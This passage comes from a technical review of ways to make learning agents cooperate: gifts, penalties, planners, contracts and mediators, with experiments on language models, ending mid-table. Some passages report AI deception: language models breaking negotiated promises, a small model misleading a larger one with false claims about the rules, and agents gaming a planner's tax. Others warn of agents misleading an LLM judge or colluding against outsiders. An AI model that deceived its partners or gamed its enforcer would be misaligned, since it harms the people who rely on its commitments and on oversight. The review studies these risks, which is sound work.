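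Yang and colleagues found that LIO was sensitive to $\lambda$. A large value drove the payments to zero before either side could learn their effect, while a value of zero could lead to wasteful payments. Values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. At 0.0001, a payment of 2 lowers the giver's objective by only 0.0002. The recipient receives far more than the giver loses, so LIO at these settings is closer to a subsidy than to a trade.

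### What LIO agents learned

In Escape Room, groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible totals of 9 and 8. One agent went to the door, and the others pulled the lever and received payments for it. LIO also solved the five-agent game. In a decentralised version of LIO, each agent fitted a model to its co-player's actions and differentiated through an imagined update. It also solved the two- and three-player games, but more slowly. It still needed the co-player's observations and rewards, which agents with different owners may not share.

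In the prisoner's dilemma, two LIO agents nearly reached a total reward of −2, which is the total for mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues prove that LIO agents learn to cooperate in this game when gradients are exact. But neither the proof nor the experiment deducts payments from the giver's reward. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2, so a payment between 1 and 2 would benefit both agents even if it were fully deducted. Neither the proof nor the experiment shows that LIO agents would learn to make such a payment.

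A LIO agent paired with an ordinary learner, which could receive payments but not make them, defected and paid the learner to cooperate. Their combined reward was near −3 per round, with 0 for the payer and −3 for the paid agent before payments. A payment of more than 1 per round leaves the paid agent better off than mutual defection would, but the pair still gets 1 less per round than it would from mutual cooperation.

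Two LIO agents also learned to divide the work in small versions of Cleanup. One agent cleaned the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they collected significantly more apples than ordinary learners or inequity-averse agents, and nearly as many as agents trained centrally on the joint reward. The ordinary learners learned to clean too, but then competed for the apples. The game was easier than usual in some respects, since each agent could see the whole map and each incentive function received a signal showing who had fired the cleaning beam.

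The agents sometimes paid for the wrong action. Yang and colleagues tested this by pairing the harvesting agent with scripted partners at several points in training. At 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it paid a partner that removed waste much more than one that fired the beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it paid for misses too. Its real partner had already learned to clean successfully, so the agent no longer saw the difference between a hit and a miss. Making agents keep exploring helps them retain this distinction, but it also makes them depart from cooperation more often. A designer could avoid the problem by making agents pay for removed waste instead of shots fired, but would need to know in advance what useful work looks like.

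### Recipients that lose by accepting, and bribes

A payer can also stop paying once the recipient has formed a habit. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) proposes a measure of the resulting harm. The measure compares what an agent earns under incentives, including the payments, with what it earns as an independent learner, and counts the agent as exploited by its co-players if it would have earned more independently.

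LIO was tested in an asymmetric Escape Room, where only agent 1 could use the door and make payments, and only agent 2 could pull the lever. Two ordinary learners never cooperated, and agent 2 earned 0 by staying still. When agent 1 used LIO, the pair came close to the best total of 9, but agent 2 averaged less than 0 even counting the payments it received. Agent 1 had paid enough early on for agent 2 to learn to pull the lever. As agent 2 explored less, it kept pulling even when the payments no longer made up for the reward it lost by doing so.

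Chelărescu gave LIO agents an action for rejecting payments. This could prevent exploitation, but cooperation usually failed as well. It is also hard for an agent to learn when to refuse, because rejecting a positive payment lowers its reward immediately, while the benefit of not forming a harmful habit comes many episodes later. The same delay makes giving hard to learn. An enforced contract, covered in the next section, can set the payments in advance.

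An agent can also use payments to make others act against the group. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent in Harvest that pays its rivals to leave parts of the map unexplored, then takes the apples there. If its gifts come from a separate budget, as in two of Lupu and Precup's designs, the bribes don't reduce its own reward.

Making payments zero-sum doesn't prevent bribery, because the harm may fall on a third agent. Suppose A pays B 2 units of reward for an action that gives A 5 and takes 10 from C. A gains 3 and B gains 2, so both are willing, but the group loses 5. A designer should therefore record every agent's return, including those of agents that take no part in the payment.

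### Penalties that enrich the punisher

Agents can also discourage harmful actions by penalising them. If punishing lowers the punisher's own reward, each agent would prefer to leave it to others, which creates a second social dilemma. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, remove this dilemma by giving the fine to the punisher. In each round, an agent picks its own move and names a move to penalise. If the co-player makes that move, the agent takes 2 points from the co-player.

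In the prisoner's dilemma used by Schmid and colleagues, each agent gets a reward of 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Independent Q-learners with penalties settled on full cooperation after about 500 rounds, but some runs without penalties ended in mutual defection. Schmid and colleagues also report more cooperation in groups of up to 128 agents when random pairs could penalise each other.

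However, an agent can also gain by penalising cooperation. If its co-player is certain to cooperate, it earns 2 every round by naming "cooperate" as the action to penalise. If both agents do this, the fines cancel, but each could avoid its own fine by defecting. In a single round, the only equilibrium has each agent cooperating half the time. The full cooperation in the experiments may therefore have lasted only because the agents explored less and less over the 4,000 rounds.

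### Costly penalties aimed by a learned predictor

In Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, punishing costs the punisher as much as it costs the target in most experiments. Their method, APC, has to work out which actions deserve a penalty. Agent $i$ first trains a network to choose the action of agent $j$ that would most reduce agent $i$'s own reward, with a bonus of weight $\beta$ for spreading its choices. The probabilities that maximise this objective are

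$$\sigma^{ij}(a)\propto e^{-r^i(a)/\beta},$$

where $r^i(a)$ is agent $i$'s reward if agent $j$ takes action $a$. An action counts as defection if its probability is above average. Suppose one of four actions costs agent $i$ 2, the others cost nothing, and $\beta=1$. The harmful action gets a probability of 0.71 and the others about 0.10 each, so only the harmful one counts as defection.

The size of the penalty is proportional to this probability, with the full penalty for the most harmful action. Agent $i$ also punishes less often if punishment isn't working. It divides its history into windows and checks whether defection decreased in each one. If punishment failed in six of the last eight windows, the agent punishes only a quarter of the defections it sees.

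In a public goods game, five agents can each put 1 into a pool, which the game triples and shares equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of the 1 it puts in, so it loses 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a non-contributor $\delta$, contributing becomes worthwhile when $4\delta>0.4$, or $\delta>0.1$. In the experiments, the agents all contributed when the fine was 0.3 or more, for any cost of punishing up to 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost 0.4 or less.

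The calculation assumes that everyone punishes. APC ensures this by making punishment a fixed rule, so an agent can't learn to save its own reward by leaving punishment to others. This avoids the second dilemma but doesn't solve it, and the method suits agents whose owners agree to install the rule.

Tang and colleagues tested APC in four grid games, over five runs each:

| Total reward from the game | Coin Game | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
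|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| APC with an untrained predictor | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 61 |
| APC that always punishes defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |

In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives each of four agents a reward of 6 and takes 4 from the agent that clears it, so the maximum total reward for six piles is 120. APC nearly reached this maximum, and most of its gain came from the trained predictor. Adjusting how often to punish didn't matter among APC agents, because they soon stopped defecting, but it reduced the reward lost to punishing scripted agents that never changed their behaviour.

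Agents that are rewarded for punishing others can pursue that reward at the expense of the game. Schmid and colleagues' method did worse than ordinary learners in three of the four games, and Tang and colleagues explain that its agents pursued income from penalties and neglected the game. With another method, which rewards agents for enforcing a group norm, both players in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action and collecting no coins.

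APC has weaknesses too. Its predictor measures harm to the punisher, which isn't always harm to the group. The penalty scale is relative, so the worst available action gets the full penalty even if it does little damage. The designer also has to set the full penalty high enough to offset the gain from defection, for example 1.1 in the Coin Game, where a coin is worth 1.

Agents that choose when to punish need time to learn to do it well. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents became marked when they ate a forbidden berry. The agents first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents, then punished marked ones more and more often. They ate fewer forbidden berries only after that. A designer who ends training early could wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

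### Gifts weighted by how much a co-player helps

An agent can protect itself from exploitation by paying only those that help it. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, built this into a method called LASE. Each agent gives away a share of its reward, and it loses what it gives. The share that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$ is

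$$w^{ij}=\frac{Q^i(o^i,\mathbf a)-\sum_b\hat\pi^j(b)\,Q^i(o^i,a^{-j},b)}{(N-1)\,(\max_b Q^i-\min_b Q^i)},$$

where $b$ runs over the actions agent $j$ could have taken. The numerator is the Reciprocator's measure of help or harm, applied to agent $j$'s effect on agent $i$. If the result is negative, the share is zero. To predict agent $j$'s actions, agent $i$ turns its own observation into an estimate of what agent $j$ sees, and asks what it would do there itself.

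In a game with two players and two actions, if agent $i$ expects its co-player to cooperate with probability $q$, it gives the co-player a share $1-q$ of its own reward for cooperating. LASE therefore gives a co-player less for cooperation that agent $i$ already expects. A co-player expected to cooperate half the time gets half of agent $i$'s reward when it cooperates, while one expected to cooperate 90% of the time gets a tenth.

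This limits how far cooperation can go. In Kong and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1.2 and its co-player gets −0.2. If both agents cooperate with probability $q$ and share by this rule, cooperating in a single round earns an agent $1-1.2q$ more than defecting. This advantage disappears at $q=0.83$. The trained agents cooperated somewhat more, at about 0.93, but also stopped short of full cooperation.

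In Cleanup, LASE agents earned more than ordinary learners, LIO agents and inequity-averse agents, but less than agents trained on the group's total reward. LIO did poorly in all four grid games that Kong and colleagues tried, and they found it hard to choose a suitable payment size for it.

LASE agents also earned more equal rewards. On a scale where 1 means perfect equality, they scored 0.80 and agents trained on the total scored 0.50. In a run that Kong and colleagues examined closely, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and received the most gifts, while two of the four agents trained on the total earned nothing.

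A LASE agent can also influence agents of other kinds. Kong and colleagues placed one with three ordinary learners in Cleanup, and its gifts led one of the learners to clean. When they replaced the LASE agent with an agent trained on the group's total reward, that agent did all the cleaning itself and got no reward. The two groups earned about the same total. With scripted co-players, the LASE agent gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that never did. Kong and colleagues left open what happens if agents can refuse gifts.

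### A planner that sets incentives for everyone

A single planner can set payments for all the agents, so none of them bears the cost. With unlimited funds, it could pay each agent the sum of the others' rewards, so that all agents have the same reward. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, look for cheaper incentives. After each round, their planner, with parameters $\psi$, adds a reward or penalty to each agent's own reward.

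The planner wants to maximise $V$, the players' total return from the game. Its payments don't affect $V$ directly, so an ordinary gradient would be zero. It therefore considers the total return after each player's next learning step, of size $\delta$, and follows

$$\sum_i\delta\,\big(\nabla_\psi\nabla_{\theta^i}V^p_i\big)^\top\nabla_{\theta^i}V,$$

where $V^p_i$ is the return that player $i$ expects from the planner's payments. The two factors have the same roles as in LIO, but the planner counts everyone's return and predicts the learning step instead of waiting for it.

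Baumann and colleagues tested the planner with two players in three games, with ten runs per setting. The players started by cooperating a quarter of the time. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds of learning:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| Planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
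| Planner that can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner with estimated returns | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation continued without the planner only in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* relies on the same property. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains by defecting as soon as the incentives end, so the planner has to keep providing them.

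The planner can stay in place without paying or fining the players much. If players cooperate a quarter of the time, a reward of 1 for cooperating averages 0.25 per move, while a fine of 1 for defecting averages 0.75. Once they cooperate 99% of the time, the reward averages 0.99 and the fine 0.01. The planner learned to reward cooperation at first and then switch to fines, and the amount it handed out fell towards zero, since players who believe they will be fined rarely defect.

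A planner that could only move reward between players did worst in the stag hunt, with large differences between runs. Redistribution can't make both players worse off when both hunt hare, or better off when both hunt stag. Estimating returns from play instead of calculating them lowered cooperation in all three games, most in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. It also raised the average incentive in the prisoner's dilemma from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. The basic method needs the players' parameters. Baumann and colleagues suggest fitting a model to the players' actions instead, but didn't test this.

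*The AI Economist* (2020) uses a learning planner to set taxes in a simulated economy. The planner observes public information, such as incomes and resources, and chooses one tax schedule for everyone, whereas Baumann and colleagues' planner can make a separate offer to each agent. Higher taxes can make incomes more equal but also discourage work, so the planner has to learn how agents respond.

Training the agents and the planner together is unstable, because each has to learn while the other keeps changing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the developers therefore train in two phases. The agents first learn under random taxes, so they can respond sensibly to many tax schedules. The planner then starts learning, and both adapt together.

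In a simple economy where the optimal tax was known independently, the planner found that tax to within statistical noise, which is a strong check on the method. In more complex economies, *The AI Economist* (2021) reports that the planner balanced equality and productivity better than the comparison methods did, even though agents learned to game the tax. This result is harder to apply to a real economy. The survey points out that the ranking of tax schedules depends on the chosen measure of welfare, and that the simulated agents can respond only with the actions the designer gave them. Real taxpayers might respond in other ways, such as by moving away.

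A planner also concentrates the power to set rewards. In a review, Chelărescu objects that Baumann and colleagues assume a benevolent planner whose payments and penalties the players can't refuse. The learning rule doesn't require benevolence, and if $V$ were the planner's own profit instead of the players' total return, the same rule would steer the players towards whatever increased that profit.

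## Binding agreements: contracts and mediators

A planner needs the power to set everyone's rewards. Agents can instead agree on payments among themselves, but something has to enforce the agreement. Without enforcement, a promise to cooperate is cheap talk, and an agent that promises to pay for cooperation gains by breaking its promise. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) point out in *Get It in Writing* that, for this reason, the option to give reward away after acting doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria. A contract fixes the payments before anyone acts.

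### A contract on the prisoner's dilemma

Add 3 to each payoff used so far, so that each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Now suppose the players sign a contract under which a defector pays a cooperating partner $t$. Each player's reward becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | $t$ |
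| Defect | $3-t$ | 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when $2>3-t$. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when $t>1$. Both conditions hold when $t>1$, so cooperating is then the best choice whatever the partner does. At $t=1.5$, for example, both players get 1.5 when only one cooperates. Since both prefer to cooperate, neither has to pay. They also have a reason to sign, because each gets 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

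A contract changes agents' rewards but leaves every action available. In Cleanup, for example, the other agents can agree to give one agent some of their reward for each piece of waste it removes from the river. If agents instead bound themselves to particular actions, without transferring reward, no selfish agent would agree to clean the river while the others eat the apples.

### Proposal, acceptance and play

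Christoffersen and colleagues add two stages to the start of a Markov game:

1. One agent proposes a contract $\theta$. For each state and joint action, it specifies how much reward moves between the agents, and it may include a payment on signing. The transfers always add up to zero.
2. Every agent accepts or rejects the contract, and a single rejection blocks it.
3. The agents play the original game. If all of them accepted, agent $i$ receives $r^i(s,\mathbf a)+\theta^i(s,\mathbf a)$ at each step.

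They prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game gives the highest possible total return. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents' policies are best responses to one another from every state, including states the agents never reach. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat to refuse to clean under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

Let $W^*$ be the highest possible total return and $V^j_0$ the return agent $j$ expects without a contract. The proof has four steps:

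1. Every other agent can reject the contract, so it accepts only if it gets at least $V^j_0$. The proposer can therefore get at most $W^*-\sum_{j\ne i}V^j_0$.
2. The proposer can reach this limit. Its contract fines any departure from the best joint policy heavily enough to make the departure unprofitable. It also charges each other agent a signing fee equal to everything that agent would gain from the agreement.
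3. A contract that led to a lower total would leave less for the proposer, so the proposer has no reason to choose one.
4. The other agents are now indifferent and might refuse. But the proposer could then win them over by lowering the fee slightly, and an even smaller reduction would always be better. It would have no best offer, so refusal can't be part of an equilibrium.

In the dilemma above, each player gets 1 without a contract, and the best total is 4. The proposer can therefore add a signing fee of 1, which leaves it with 3 and its partner with 1. The total doubles, but the partner gains nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers limit the size of transfers if they want fairer results, though this may reduce the total.

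The theorem also requires that every agent observe the full state and that the contract be able to depend on everyone's actions. If the next state always reveals who departed from the policy, the contract can depend on states alone, so nobody has to observe actions. Transfers may have to be as large as $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the most an agent could earn in the whole game, which is 100 for rewards of up to 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$.

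The proof assumes that only one agent can propose contracts. If several can, an agent may first steer the game into a state where it would do well without an agreement, and then demand more from the next proposer. The proof also assumes that agents accept any contract they would gain from. When all agents vote at once, an agent that expects someone else to reject loses nothing by rejecting too, so everyone may reject a contract that would benefit them all.

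### Learning to write and sign contracts

An agent can't judge a contract until it knows how the group will behave under it. If agents learn to propose, accept and play all at once, they respond badly to every contract at first, and the proposer may give up on a good one. MOCA, the training method of Christoffersen and colleagues, therefore has two phases. In the first, which takes up nine tenths of the training, the agents play under random contracts and learn how to respond to each. In the second, this behavior stays fixed while the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept. The AI Economist used random taxes in its first training phase for a similar reason.

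They tested MOCA in five games with groups of two, four and eight agents. For each game, the researchers decided what the contract would pay for, and the agents learned only the amount. Three of the contracts were:

| Game | Who pays, and for what | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | The other agents pay for each piece of waste removed | 0 to 0.2 |
| Harvest | An agent pays the others if it eats an apple with fewer than four others nearby | 0 to 10 |
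| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays cars in proportion to how far they stay behind it | 0 to 100 |

In Emergency Merge, each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. The cars lose by letting the ambulance pass, so they agree to it only if the ambulance compensates them.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best total reward at every group size, while selfish agents and agents that could only give gifts did not. Training all the stages at once also worked there, but it fell short in Cleanup with four or eight agents. In the three more complex games, MOCA almost always did at least as well as a single controller trained on the total reward, and often did much better. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the map was so large that they hardly competed, and selfish agents did best. The single controller can be outperformed because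 the number of joint actions it has to choose from grows exponentially with the number of agents.

These results show that agents can learn how much reward to offer once someone has identified which behavior to reward. Identifying that behavior can be harder, as it was for the LIO agents that rewarded cleaning shots that missed.

### Side payments without a veto

Contracts can do harm if an agent can bind itself without anyone else's consent. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, studied games in which players make binding offers to pay one another before they act. They found that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing.

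Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate the problem with an uneven game of chicken. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2 and 0 | −10 and −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Suppose player 1 promises to pay 20 if this happens, which lowers its payoff there from 1 to −19. Going straight is then better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, so player 2 does best to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 0. The seemingly generous promise works as a threat, and player 1 never has to pay.

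Geffner and colleagues show that a veto over the promises solves this problem, but they consider it unrealistic to let players cancel one another's binding contracts. Instead, they propose rounds in which every player may promise a little more, up to a cap, and all the promises become public. After each round, the players vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they all play the game with the promises made so far.

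In one of their examples, two players each choose A or B. Both get 0 if both choose A, and both lose 2 if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 loses 3, so player 2 prefers A. If promises are capped at 1 per round, player 1 can promise 1 more in each of six rounds, to be paid if both choose B. They then both choose B and get 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, they stop making promises and both play A. The cap makes the threat of playing A credible, because no single round of promises can stop mutual A from being an equilibrium.

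They prove that this approach works from almost any Nash equilibrium. With a suitable cap, the players can reach any division of the highest total payoff that gives each of them more than the original equilibrium. The exceptions are equilibria that a tiny change in payoffs can destroy. In one such game, a small promise by player 1 removes an equilibrium worth 5 to each player and leaves one worth at least 9 to player 1 and 2 to player 2.

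Smaller caps require more rounds, and the players still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split. They prove that a good equilibrium exists, but not that learning agents would find it.

In *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, Kavner (2026) studies agents that choose between alternatives and fall back on a default unless they all agree, so each agent has a veto. He proves that even when groups of agents can deviate together, a stable set of payments always exists and leads to the alternative with the highest total value. In his example, four of five agents like the default at least as much as the alternative, but the fifth values the alternative at 11 and the default at 3. The fifth agent pays the others 4 in total, just enough to make them indifferent, and is left with 7.

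### Mediators

A mediator gets agents to cooperate without moving any reward. It announces in advance how it will act for every possible group of agents that delegate their choices to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can promise to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player that delegates alone. With the payoffs above, a player's reward is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
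|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is at least as good as either alternative whatever the partner does, and better than both if the partner delegates.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) cites a proof that in any symmetric game, some mediator can achieve the highest total reward with every agent willing to delegate to it. This guarantee doesn't hold when agents have different roles. In Emergency Merge, for example, a mediator can't compensate the cars for waiting.

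With three or more agents, some may stay out and benefit from the cooperation of those that delegate to a mediator. Suppose three agents can each put 1 into a pool, which the game doubles and shares equally. If all contribute, each gains 1. If only two delegate and the mediator contributes for both, they gain 1/3 each, while the third agent gains 4/3 by staying out and keeping its 1. If the mediator contributes only 75% of the time when two delegate, the outsider's average gain falls to 1, the same as it would gain by joining.

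Ivanov and colleagues train a mediator to find such terms, alongside agents that have "delegate" as an extra action. The mediator's main aim is to maximise the total return of $C$, the group of agents that delegate, under two constraints. An agent in the group must expect at least as much as it would get by leaving, and an agent outside must expect no more than it would get by joining. When it chooses an action for agent $i$, the mediator therefore learns from the reward

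$$\sum_{j\in C}r^j+\lambda_i\,r^i-\sum_{j\notin C}\mu_j\,r^j.$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ rises when agent $i$ would do better by leaving, which makes the mediator favor that agent more. $\mu_j$ rises when outsider $j$ does better than it would by joining, which makes the mediator cooperate less while the group is incomplete. To set these weights, the mediator's critic estimates what each agent would earn inside and outside the group, so it needs every agent's observations and rewards during training.

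The table gives average rewards in pool games of different sizes, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Mediator without constraints | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Mediator with constraints | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time when only two delegated, close to the theoretical 75%. In larger groups, few agents delegated to the unconstrained mediator.

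The length of the commitment mattered even more in a repeated version with three agents. When agents could leave after every step, the reward was 0.145 without the constraints and 0.478 with them. When agents had to commit for ten steps at a time, it was 0.963 without the constraints and 0.986 with them. So a designer who can make delegation last may not need the constraints. Ivanov and colleagues used only small games with a known best policy, so it is unclear how well mediators learn in games like Cleanup.

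A mediator can also make agents delegate by punishing those that don't, but this tends to reduce everyone's reward. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mediator that improves the outcome for agents that delegate without making any of them worse off. It greatly increased total reward in their experiments, which included a sequential social dilemma. When the mediator's model of what agents wanted was wrong, results fell back to about the level without a mediator, because agents could still act for themselves.

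### Contracts and mediators compared with repetition and reputation

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms using language models, each told to maximise its own points. The models, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, counted as two models.

The four dilemmas were the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the proceeds. In the traveler's dilemma, two players name prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other.

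With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players got a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. For contracts and mediators, every model proposed a design and the players voted on the proposals. They then played under the winning design, but each could still refuse to sign the contract or delegate to the mediator.

The table gives average welfare, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models with above-average payoffs became more common over 1,000 steps:

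| | All models equally common | After selection for payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium, although reputation may require the fuller records. The differences in the table therefore come from how well the models used the mechanisms. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under each mechanism. Contracts and mediation both clearly outperformed reputation, but contracts' lead over mediation is uncertain because results varied considerably between the dilemmas.

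A group needed only one good proposal, since its members could vote for it. Contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative in 94% of proposals for the public goods game and 81% for the prisoner's dilemma. For the trust game, the figure was only 50% to 67% for most models. Once the players had signed a contract, the right move was usually obvious. With mediators, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even after the vote. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option, but then picked a move at random to "stay unpredictable". It averaged 0.24 with mediation, while three other models scored above 0.85.

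Contracts also led to unequal shares. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than universal cooperation would have given it, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

The researchers prompted these models but did not train them in the games, and selection changed only how common each model was, without teaching it anything. The experiment therefore shows how well models use a mechanism explained to them, not whether agents would learn to use it by trial and error.

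### Contracts that language models negotiate for themselves

In CoopEval, a contract covers a single choice. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), models negotiate terms for a whole sequence of moves. Two players cross a four-by-four board, and stepping on a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so a player often needs its partner's chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and one that doesn't gets nothing.

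Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but could break these promises. Across six models, each playing against a copy of itself, they broke 32% of them on average. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. The researchers then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before the game:

- **A coded contract for squares.** A judge, which was another language model, turned the negotiated terms into a list of squares and payments. If both players approved the list, a program moved the chips automatically. A player that couldn't make a payment it owed scored zero.
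- **A verbal contract for squares.** The players kept their conversation as the contract. The judge reread it at every turn and decided whether it covered the move.
- **A coded contract for points.** A player promised its partner up to 20 points, payable on reaching the goal.

Coded contracts for squares raised the joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with these contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with verbal contracts.

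Verbal and coded contracts both covered about 2.6 of the four squares that players needed per game. Players with coded contracts arranged more of the missing payments during play. Those with verbal contracts proposed only half as many, and when they refused a proposal, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time. They apparently believed that it already covered everything they needed. A designer can reduce such errors by showing both agents an explicit list of terms and checking whether those terms are enough to complete the task.

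On some boards, only one player needed help. Coded contracts for squares raised that player's average reward by 68%, but the stronger player had no significant gain. The stronger player loses 5 points for each chip it gives away, so it should have asked for something in return. Contracts for points allow this compensation, but they also led to the most unequal deals. On 39% of these boards, only one player received points from the other. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained an average of 7.4 points from the agreement.

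The experiment used older models and usually ran each model once per board. Since each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the results don't show how a weaker model would fare against a stronger one.

### Who enforces, and what the enforcer can see

In simulations, the program that calculates rewards also enforces the contract, so no agent can break it. Agents with different owners need an enforcer that can take money or other assets from them. Any part of a fine that an agent can't pay has no effect.

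The enforcer must be able to tell who broke the agreement. Suppose it detects a defector with probability $d$ and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability $f$, and anyone it accuses pays $t$ to the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating costs a player 1 but lowers its expected fine by $(d-f)t$, so the contract works only if

$$t>\frac{1}{d-f}.$$

With perfect detection, any fine above 1 deters defection. If the enforcer catches half of all defectors and wrongly accuses a tenth of cooperators, the fine must exceed 2.5. No fine works if the enforcer accuses defectors and cooperators at the same rate.

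Wyse and colleagues report that their judge was highly accurate, but their players weren't trained to mislead it. When a language model interprets the terms, there is a real risk that players will learn to mislead it. In the Trust-and-Split experiments described earlier, a small model learned to win by making false claims about the rules, which a larger model believed.

A mediator chooses the actions of the agents that delegate to it, so it doesn't have to detect whether they defect. Ivanov and colleagues note that an agent can't pretend to delegate and then act differently. However, the agents' owners must be willing to hand over control and must trust the mediator to keep to its announced terms.

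Enforcement can also make harmful agreements more reliable. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may collude at the expense of others. This problem does not arise in the theorem about optimal contracts, because every agent in the game can reject the contract. In the earlier example of bribery, A paid B for an action that gave A 5 and cost C 10. If C could veto the agreement, A would have to offer C at least 10 to gain 5, so there would be no deal. But a contract that is best for everyone who signs it may still harm people or agents outside the game, who have no veto.

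## Testing the behaviour that results

A contract can harm outsiders and still look like a success, because the returns of the agents that signed it don't include the harm. Training agents only with copies of themselves can hide other faults. The following procedure applies to any of the mechanisms:

1. Train the whole group several times from different random seeds. Compare self-play, where agents play copies of themselves, with cross-play, where agents from separate runs play together.
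2. Add partners that the agent never met in training, including cooperators, defectors and extorters. Try the agent both in the majority and as a lone newcomer.
3. Freeze the agent's policy and train a new agent to exploit it, until the new agent stops improving.
4. Switch the mechanism off in the trained group, and also train a group from scratch without it.
5. In every test, report each agent's reward beside the total, and include anyone outside the game whom the agents affect.

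### Four agents with the same self-play score

In the invented example below, four agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from the previous section. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

- Trusting always cooperates.
- Lenient cooperates unless its partner has defected in more than half of the last 100 rounds.
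- Reciprocal plays tit-for-tat.
- Clannish cooperates with copies of itself and extorts everyone else. It copies their last move 80% of the time and otherwise defects.

Each cell gives the agent's long-run average reward, followed by its partner's. The extorter in the third column treats every partner the way Clannish treats strangers.

| | Copy of itself | Constant defector | Extorter | Constant cooperator |
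|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2.0 and 2.0 | 0.0 and 3.0 | 1.6 and 2.2 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
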